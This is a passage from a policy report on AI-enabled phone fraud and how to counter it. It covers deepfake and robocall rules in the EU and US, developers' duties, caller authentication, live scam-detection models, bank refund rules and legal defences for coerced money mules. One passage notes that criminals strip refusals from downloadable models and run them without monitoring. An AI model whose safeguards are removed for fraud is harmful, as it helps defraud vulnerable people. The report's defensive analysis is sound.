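The Act's rules on deepfakes have a similarly odd result. The Act exempts purely personal use of AI, but the European Commission treats any use that regularly earns money as professional. Scammers who regularly make money from cloned voices therefore have a legal duty to label them. They will ignore it, and the police can already charge them with much more serious offences.

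Disclosure can still help by making honest systems easy to recognise and by exposing companies like the one behind the dating apps, which promised that everyone was human. But people who get used to AI callers announcing themselves may assume that a caller who doesn't is human.

### American rules and bills

In February 2024 the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Robocalls that use them can still be lawful, although the FCC headed its news release "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) explains that callers need prior consent, unless there is an emergency or another exemption, and must identify themselves and comply with opt-out rules. Violators risk an FCC investigation and class-action lawsuits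 in which each call counts separately.

The ruling took effect immediately and lets regulators pursue a bulk caller even if they cannot prove fraud. It does not require the caller to disclose that the voice is AI. The FCC proposed requiring that disclosure later in 2024, and EPIC supported the proposal, along with a requirement for explicit consent to calls from conversational AI or cloned voices. *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules*, from the voice-agent vendor CallSphere, describes the question as unsettled in 2026 and advises customers to disclose anyway. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

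Several bills on AI fraud are pending in Congress. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed all of those below as introduced but not passed.

| Bill | What it would do | Whom it would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| QUIET Act | Require disclosure of AI in robocalls and raise penalties for AI impersonation | Bulk callers |
| AI Scam Prevention Act | Ban AI impersonation intended to defraud and require disclosure in calls and texts | Fraudsters and lawful AI callers |
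| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Ban digital impersonation intended to defraud and support work with foreign police | Fraudsters |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Raise penalties for financial crimes that use AI | Fraudsters |
| NO FAKES Act | Give people rights over digital copies of their voice and appearance | People who make or publish copies |

A Senate committee approved the NO FAKES Act in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), so the bill has gone further than the tracker's label suggests. The only law Steptoe listed as enacted was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. It could help some victims of sexual blackmail once a picture is online, but it does not cover fraudulent calls.

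New offences would add little where prosecutors can already charge wire fraud, as they did in the New York case involving cloned executives. The disclosure duties would be new, but criminals have the most reason to ignore them. According to Steptoe's summary, none of the five bills would require cloning companies to verify consent or voice platforms to check their customers.

Bills that punish only fraudsters are politically easier. Microsoft, AARP (which represents older Americans) and the Bank Policy Institute all support the AI Fraud Accountability Act, according to the Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester. In its March 2026 framework, the Trump administration also favours stronger law enforcement against AI fraud and opposes a new AI regulator, according to the legislative news site Legis1. In November, Schoeff (2026) reported on a proposal for a national anti-fraud office (*Britt bill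 would launch national office to combat financial fraud*).

### How much responsibility developers should bear

The case for holding developers responsible is that they can spot misuse before a victim complains, can change a model for all its users at once, and earn money from the accounts that criminals pay for. In July 2026 Deborah Del Mastro told a Senate hearing about the call that used a voice that was supposedly her daughter's. IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026) reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had written to OpenAI, Meta and other companies to ask how they protect older and disabled people.

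In written testimony for the same hearing, Winters (2026) argued that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available. The timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, but the argument for a duty on developers holds even if AI is not the main cause, as long as they can prevent some of the harm at a reasonable cost.

The 2025 versions of developers' safety frameworks contained little about fraud. These documents set out which dangerous abilities would require stronger protections or delay a release. OpenAI's covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but no longer tracked persuasion, which an earlier version had included. Anthropic's focused on weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, but its concern was severe, large-scale harm. The companies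 dealt with ordinary fraud through their usage rules, which they enforce with refusals, monitoring and bans. Skill at phone fraud alone would therefore not have delayed a model's release under OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework.

The main objection to stricter duties is that criminals can switch to downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Users can remove these models' refusals and run them without monitoring. Sun and colleagues' results with a small downloadable model suggest that criminals may lose little by switching. Gressel and colleagues nevertheless concentrated on the large companies because they host the most powerful models, which criminals already use. Scam compounds relied on ChatGPT even though downloadable models were available, so convenience evidently matters to criminals too, and controls can make the popular services less convenient for them.

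Strict checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A woman hiding from a violent husband may have good reason not to give a phone company her address. A man who is losing his speech to illness may want to clone his voice from old recordings because he can no longer read a consent sentence aloud. A clinic's appointment reminders could be cut off if they are mistaken for fraud. Companies can reduce these burdens by applying stricter checks to customers who want to make thousands of calls than to those who want one line, as the FCC is considering, and by having a person review difficult cases.

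Strict liability of the kind Krook proposes would give developers a financial reason to do more, but some companies involved in a fraud see far more of it than others. A developer that sees only a request for friendly conversation has little chance of preventing the theft, whereas a voice platform that has a recording of the whole call could reasonably be held responsible for ignoring the fraud.

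## Safeguards in phone networks, banks and households, and help for coerced people

Phone companies, banks and relatives can interrupt a fraud without knowing whether the caller is a person or a machine. Their checks also work against criminals who run their own software, whom AI developers and voice platforms cannot cut off.

### Caller authentication and blocking

Fraudsters often make a false number appear on the victim's screen, which is called spoofing. American phone companies try to prevent it with a system named STIR/SHAKEN, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed statement containing its own name, the calling number and one of three grades:

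- A: the company knows its customer and has confirmed that the customer may use the number.
- B: the company knows its customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
- C: the company can confirm neither, often because the call came from abroad.

The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

Even a correct A grade shows only that the caller has a right to use the number, so a fraudster can get one by renting a number and using it openly. Many A grades are also wrong. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare providers, and more than half carried an A or a B.

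The FCC blames dishonest phone companies and unclear rules. A business may get its number from one company and place its calls through another, which then doesn't know directly whether the business has a right to the number. In other cases, a reseller stands between the phone company and the caller, so the company knows only the reseller. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to specify what a company must check before it gives a call an A grade, to make resellers grade their own customers' calls, and to cut off companies that let illegal calls through.

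A rough calculation shows that an A is currently weak evidence that a call is legal. TNS, which sells call-screening services, reports that 85% of calls between the largest American carriers were signed in 2025 and that 93% of the signed calls had an A, so about 79% of all these calls had one. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have an A. If one call in 20 is illegal, an A reduces the chance that a particular call is illegal from 5% to about 3%. The calculation is rough because the 79% and 48% come from different samples.

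The system also works only on internet-based networks, and many smaller companies still use older equipment. TNS (2025) reported that just 21% of calls outside the top carriers were signed in the first half of 2025.

Phone companies can block calls even if they have no signature, for instance when the displayed number could not have made a call. But Convo, which provides phone calls for deaf people through sign-language interpreters, told the FCC that its users' calls may get a C rating and be blocked unfairly.

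Singapore is trying to make genuine official calls easier to recognise. Its police will pilot a single number prefix for their calls to the public, and large banks now send a notice in their own app when they ring a customer. The notice is much better evidence that a call is genuine than a phone number is, because a fraudster would have to break into the bank's system to send one. But it only protects customers who realise when it is missing, and it doesn't help against callers posing as relatives.

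### Live warnings during a call

Software on the phone can listen to a conversation and warn the user. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, tested five language models for this task on Chinese transcripts of scam and ordinary calls. After each speaker's turn, the model classified the conversation so far as fraud or safe.

On transcripts of real calls, the models missed at most 2% of scams and wrongly flagged at most about 6% of ordinary calls. These calls came from public video sites, where people may be more likely to post obvious scams. The models raised many more false alarms on the second set, because the researchers had filled its invented ordinary calls with suspicious words such as "payment". In a second version of the test, the model could also answer "uncertain" and wait for more of the conversation.

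| Model | Ordinary calls flagged | Scams missed | Ordinary calls flagged, with "uncertain" | Scams missed, with "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30% | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0% | 29% | 2% |
| GLM4 | 43% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Doubao | 6% | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| ERNIE | 43% | 0% | 17% | 6% |

The table covers the invented calls. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision (the share of warnings that were correct) and recall (the share of scams caught), assuming equal numbers of scams and ordinary calls, which is consistent with the published accuracy figures.

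All five models were more accurate live than when reading the finished transcript on the real calls, but less accurate live on the invented ones, perhaps because they had to judge on incomplete evidence after every turn. In one invented call, an airline agent was rebooking a flight. Without the "uncertain" option, the detector raised the alarm at the fifteenth turn, when the agent mentioned payment for the change. With the option, it waited and correctly classified the call as safe at the end, 13 turns later. In a fake bank call, a wait that long could give the victim time to read out a code.

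With GPT-4's false-alarm rate of 30%, a person who gets two genuine calls a week about payments or identity checks would receive a false alarm about every 12 days. Shen and colleagues warn that people who get too many false alarms may ignore the warnings or turn them off. All five models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. However, the test used finished transcripts, so it could not measure whether a frightened person would hang up when warned. A caller posing as a police officer can also tell the victim to expect a warning and ignore it.

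The detector has to process everything both people say, including what a doctor or a lawyer tells the user. Running the model on the phone keeps the conversation there, but a model small enough for a phone may be less accurate. Google has offered such a feature on some Pixel phones since 2025. It is off by default, and it beeps during the call so that the other person knows it is on.

### Bots that keep scammers talking

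Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* describes an Australian company, Apate, whose bots pose as potential victims. Its founder, Dali Kaafar, got the idea when he kept a scammer on the phone for 44 minutes. The phone company TPG has diverted nearly 590,000 suspicious calls to the bots. Apate says the bots have held 2.5 million conversations and used up 17 years of scammers' time, or about three and a half minutes per conversation.

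Seventeen years is about 149,000 hours. A gang would pay about $300,000 for that time at the $2 an hour that Heiding gave for a caller in the Philippines, and about $120,000 at $0.80 an hour, the cheapest rate for a voice agent in the earlier comparison. Supply matters more than price, because a person who is talking to a bot cannot call anyone else, whereas a gang with automated callers can open another line. Apate also has to pay for its side of the conversation, so two bots talking to each other might cost the defender as much as the criminal.

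The bots ask callers for bank account details, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and fraudulent websites, and Apate passes these to banks and phone companies. This information should remain useful if the callers are automated, because an automated caller still has to tell its victim where to send the money. If the bank closes that account, the gang has to find another money mule. Apate says this has helped its clients identify frauds before customers lost money, but all the figures come from Apate itself, and they do not include how many of the diverted callers were innocent.

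### Payment delays and mule accounts

Banks matter because most victims send the money themselves. In Singapore, victims made the transfer in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The bank sees these payments coming from the real customer's usual device.

Delaying a payment gives the customer time to speak to someone other than the caller. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation is narrower, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Customers could set their own spending limits, and by default an increase would take effect only four hours after they asked for it. Turning off this delay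 would also involve a wait.

A four-hour payment delay would outlast most fake bank calls but not a digital arrest. Delays also hold up honest payments, such as a deposit that a flat buyer has to pay the same day, which is a reason to apply them only to unusual payments.

The bank that receives the money can look for mule accounts. A typical warning sign is a student's account that suddenly receives large payments from strangers and is emptied within minutes. Police and banks in Singapore have tested a shared list of known scam details, which allowed the banks to find accounts that no victim had yet reported. Mules are a bottleneck for the gang, so closing one account can block payments from every victim sent there, however many callers the gang has.

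### The UK's refund rule

Banks have a stronger reason to search for mules if they have to pay when they miss one. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who were tricked into sending money to a fraudster, normally within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Banks can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were too careless, but not if a vulnerability made it materially harder for the customer to protect themselves.

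The regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to assess the rule's first year. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these frauds was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. There was no comparison group, because the rule applied to every bank at once. The evaluation also found that fraud fell most at the banks with the worst records, which had the most to gain from better checks. That supports the rule, but banks with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next even without a new policy.

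The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) says banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost to frauds covered by the refund rule, in the 18 months to March 2026. Frontier Economics puts the refund rate at 65%, up from 54% before the rule, but its figure includes frauds that the rule does not cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a customer's own accounts. Only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were within the rule. The refund rate also ranged from 21% to 94% between banks, although some of that variation came from how they recorded cases.

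The benefits of the rule depend heavily on where the fraudsters went next.

| Item | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud covered by the rule | +£73 million |
| Banks' extra costs | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| Net benefit | £17 million to £29 million |
| Likely fall in frauds not yet reported | +£18 million |
| Rise in international fraud, if the rule caused it | −£39 million |
| Net benefit with both adjustments | −£4 million to £8 million |

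Frontier Economics expects the true result to be positive, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but the estimate leaves out any shift into cryptocurrency fraud, which would reduce the rule's benefit.

A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment* (2026) notes that the regulator has found no evidence that customers became significantly more careless because they expected a refund, as some people had feared. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. However, only 24% of consumers knew about the reimbursement rule, so most could not have become careless because of it. This effect will be easier to test once more people know about the rule.

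Banks object that they are paying for other companies' failures. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) argues that they often have to compensate victims even when the fraud began somewhere the bank had no control over. In Singapore, 89% of scams began on online platforms, which supports the complaint. But the bank that holds a mule's account controls that account, which is a good reason to charge it a share of the compensation. The banks' argument is stronger as a case for making phone companies and platforms pay a share too.

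### Refunds in the EU and Australia

A European Parliament committee approved the EU's new payment rules on 1 December 2026, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The rules would apply 21 months after they enter into force, so probably from late 2028. A bank would have to refund a customer who was deceived by someone posing as that bank, unless it had objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The customer would have to report the crime to the police, and the bank would have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal.

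Covering only fake bank calls leaves out some of the most effective stories. A payment to someone posing as a police officer or relative would still count as authorised by the customer. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the call from a supposed sister in distress was far more persuasive than the card-security call.

European customers already have better protection when someone else makes the payment. *BdP diz que acórdão do TJUE sobre fraudes confirma o que já* (Alves, 2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled that banks must refund such fraud immediately, even if there are signs that the customer was negligent. The bank can demand the money back later if it proves fraud or gross negligence. Victims therefore don't have to go months without their savings while the bank investigates, but they could owe back a refund they have already spent.

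From 31 March 2027, Australia will require banks, phone companies and large online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Draft codes published in May would require phone companies to stop calls from customers who have no right to use the displayed number. Banks would have to warn customers about risky payments and limit those payments where necessary. If several companies broke their duties, they would normally share the victim's loss equally.

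Under the same proposals, a victim who lost less than A$3,000 would get an automatic refund without a full investigation. The median Australian loss in 2025 was A$400, so this would cover well over half of cases. Gilbert + Tobin warns that the plan could attract fraudsters to Australia because it has no exception for careless customers. A gang could also invent victims and claim refunds just below the limit. The firm advises companies that would have to pay, but the risk is real, and limiting it will depend heavily on the requirement that losses be "verified".

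Since March 2026, Australia's financial complaints body has been able to investigate a victim's complaint about the bank that received the stolen money, even if the victim was never that bank's customer. *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus* (Libatique, 2026) describes an arrangement between that body and its counterpart for phone companies that could change how they divide responsibility.

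### Victims who do not believe the police

A refund comes after the loss, and a warning fails if the victim trusts the caller more than the bank. Singapore passed a law in January 2025 that lets the police restrict the bank accounts of someone who is likely to send money to a scammer. The police consider whether the person has already paid and is still in contact with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). The government cited the case of a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover. An order is a last resort, lasts 30 days and can be renewed up to five times, for a total of about six months, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*.

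The police have seldom used the power. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) lists 12 orders issued by 15 February 2026. One had ended early because the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the maximum time and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for access to money for daily expenses, and the police had agreed each time. Banks could not offer milder restrictions, such as a spending limit, without major changes to their systems, so the government decided not to prioritise them.

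The main objection is that adults are entitled to spend their own money foolishly, and the state does not normally stop them. The reply is that a deceived person is not making the choice they think they are. A woman who sends her savings to pay for a fiancé's operation has not chosen to give them to a gang. This argument is strong when the police have good evidence of a scam but weak when they only suspect one. The two orders that ran out also show a practical limit, because the account holder can send the money anyway after six months.

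Persuasion reaches far more people. Singapore's police and their partners stopped at least S$127.1 million of losses in the first half of 2026 by contacting people who were being scammed. In one two-month operation, the police and five banks used automated tools to disrupt more than 600 scams and prevent over S$38 million in losses, or about S$63,000 per scam, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026). These figures are the police's own estimates of what victims would have lost.

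Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in that half-year, and losses to scammers posing as officials fell by 31.7%. So many measures were in force that nobody can attribute the fall to any one of them. The police noticed that victims of these impersonators were still handing over cash and valuables in person, which checks on bank transfers cannot stop.

### Checks at home and at work

The simplest check is to hang up and ring the supposed caller on a number already known. Del Mastro did this five hours too late, and immediately learned that her daughter had not been kidnapped. The victim has to choose the number and make the call. In the Greek case, the gang offered to let victims check with a relative and then supplied the relative's cloned voice. In Britain, people can dial 159 to reach most large banks, so they do not need to look up a number while frightened.

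Kimberly Hyun, the voice researcher whom Arshad interviewed, recommends agreeing on a code word with close relatives. A caller using a voice cloned from social media clips would not know it. Unlike calling the relative back, the code word also works when the relative cannot be reached. But someone has to remember it under extreme stress, and the caller can say that the hostage is too hurt to talk. The advice is sensible, but researchers have not tested it in real kidnapping hoaxes. A code word offers no protection against a stranger posing as an official.

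Companies can require a second person to approve large payments. Arup's employee saw several apparent colleagues on the call, and the New York prosecutors describe a false lawyer who backed up the false chief executive. A second approval is therefore useful only if the company has decided in advance who must give it and the employee contacts that person separately. The rule must also apply when the chief executive says the payment is urgent.

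A passkey lets someone log in without a password or a code that they could read out. The phone stores a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the real website, after the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or passcode. The key does not work on a fake site. Singapore introduced passkeys for its national digital identity in July 2026. A passkey would stop the theft of Ruth's code in the earlier example, but not a caller who persuades her to make the transfer herself. If four in five Singapore scams involve such transfers, better logins can prevent at most one in five.

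Training has had mixed results in trials. In a field experiment published in 2014, Susanne Scheibe and colleagues warned past victims of phone fraud, then had a former telemarketer call them with a mock scam two or four weeks later. Warned people were less likely to accept the scam outright, even if their warning had described a different one. Warnings about the same scam led to more flat refusals but lost some of their effect by the fourth week.

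Workplace training against fraudulent email has done worse. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through ten simulated attacks over eight months. The failure rates of trained and untrained staff differed by less than two percentage points. The two trials suggest that a short, recent warning may be worth more than a yearly course, as the secretaries in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment also showed. They do not prove that phone training works better, because they differ in medium, victims and type of warning.

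### Help for someone under threat

A person who is being blackmailed may be afraid to report it, because doing so could expose the secret, anger the blackmailer or lead the police to a crime the victim has already committed for the gang. In a digital arrest, the callers may also be listening all the time.

Some emergency services let people call for help without speaking. In Britain, someone who rings 999 from a mobile can press 55 when prompted to show that the silent call is real. This helps a person who can use a phone unobserved for a few seconds, but the police do not automatically receive an exact location. Anonymous crime lines keep callers' identities secret, which also prevents the police from protecting them. For people who have worked for a gang, a promise of protection like the one Japan's police made to recruits may matter more than how they ask for help.

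Victims of sexual blackmail can reduce the blackmailer's power by making the picture harder to spread. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, works in three steps:

1. The victim selects the picture on their own device.
2. Software there turns it into a digital fingerprint, and the service receives only the fingerprint.
3. Participating platforms compare it with pictures that users upload and can remove a match.

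The American service Take It Down does the same for pictures of people who were under 18. Victims can use both services before anything has been published, without showing the picture to a stranger. The services cannot delete the blackmailer's own copy, search platforms that do not take part, or look inside encrypted messages. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required American platforms to remove such pictures, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request.

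When a caller has isolated a victim, the most useful help may be a visit or call from someone the victim already trusts. Outsiders ended most of the coercion cases that ended well. A bank employee who sees an unusual withdrawal can ask whether anyone has told the customer to keep it secret or lie about its purpose. If the customer is too frightened to answer, the employee can ask the police to visit. An official-looking message is less promising, because false officials are already telling the victim whom to believe.

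### Coerced mules in court

The police often meet coerced people as suspects. English law offers several defences, and they fit different situations.

| Situation | Possible defence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A courier believes she is helping the police | She did not know or suspect a crime | Showing that she was sincere |
| A mule tries to stop and the gang threatens to kill his brother | Duress | He may have joined criminals by choice |
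| A woman moves money because a blackmailer has her photographs | Usually no full defence | The threat is not one of death or serious injury |
| A trafficked worker makes scam calls | Defence for victims of slavery | Some serious crimes are excluded |

The defence of duress is available only to someone who reasonably believed that they or a person close to them faced death or serious injury, and who had no reasonable way to escape the threat. A sober person of ordinary courage must also have been likely to do the same. The defence never covers murder, and it normally fails if the accused chose to join criminals and should have foreseen such pressure. Once the accused produces enough evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it. It should not matter whether a person or a machine made the threat, since the test concerns what the accused reasonably believed.

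These conditions exclude many of the people this report covers. A victim of digital arrest fears prison and disgrace, which is not enough for duress, so she would have to rely on having been deceived. The woman with the photographs can ask prosecutors not to charge her or ask the court for a lighter sentence, but she has no right to either. Under English law, a mule risks a money-laundering conviction as soon as they begin to suspect that the money comes from crime.

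Banks and police can also penalise suspected mules before trial. The Singapore Police Force's *Police investigate 231 scammers and money mules in islandwide enforcement operation* (2026) warns that people under investigation may lose banking services and mobile lines if the police consider them a risk. A law passed in September 2026 gives the police wider powers to have suspected mules' accounts restricted. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of parliament worried about innocent people. AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities not prevented from* (2026) reports the government's assurance that people with restricted accounts can still pay for daily expenses.

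Convicted mules in Singapore can also face up to 12 strokes of the cane, at the court's discretion, according to MustShareNews' *251 people probed over 665 scam cases after 2-week S’pore-wide operation*. Such penalties may discourage students from renting out their accounts, but they also give gangs another threat to use against mules, and give mules another reason not to go to the police.

### Trafficked scam workers

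Under the non-punishment principle, states should not punish trafficked people for crimes their traffickers made them commit. The UN human rights office included it in its 2002 guidelines on trafficking, and European treaties and EU law contain versions of it. Some of these versions only require countries to allow authorities not to punish the victim, so a prosecutor may still bring charges.

Britain turned the principle into a defence in section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015. To use it, an adult must have been compelled to commit the crime as a result of slavery or exploitation, and a reasonable person in the same position must have had no realistic alternative. This is broader than duress because it does not require a threat of death or serious injury. A child need not have been compelled, but the crime must be a direct consequence of the exploitation, and a reasonable person in the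 same situation and with the same characteristics, such as age, must have been likely to do the same. Parliament excluded more than 100 serious offences, including murder, kidnapping and arson, but not ordinary fraud, so a worker whom guards beat until he made scam calls could use the defence.

A willing scammer could falsely claim to have been trafficked, particularly after a raid when nobody has papers and everyone tells a similar story. But even a worker who chose the job becomes a victim once guards stop him from leaving. It is harder to determine what he did after that, such as whether he took a promotion and began to punish others.

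Investigators have better evidence of coercion than a worker's word. They can check who held his passport, whether he could leave the site, what he was paid and whether he had asked his family or an embassy for help. The debts and fines that the Cambodian network recorded in ChatGPT are also evidence, although debt records alone do not prove captivity. Investigators can use such evidence only if they collect it before deporting or charging the workers.

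Refusing the defence to everyone would also benefit the gangs, because a captive who expects prison after a rescue has less reason to escape or to identify the people who ran the site.
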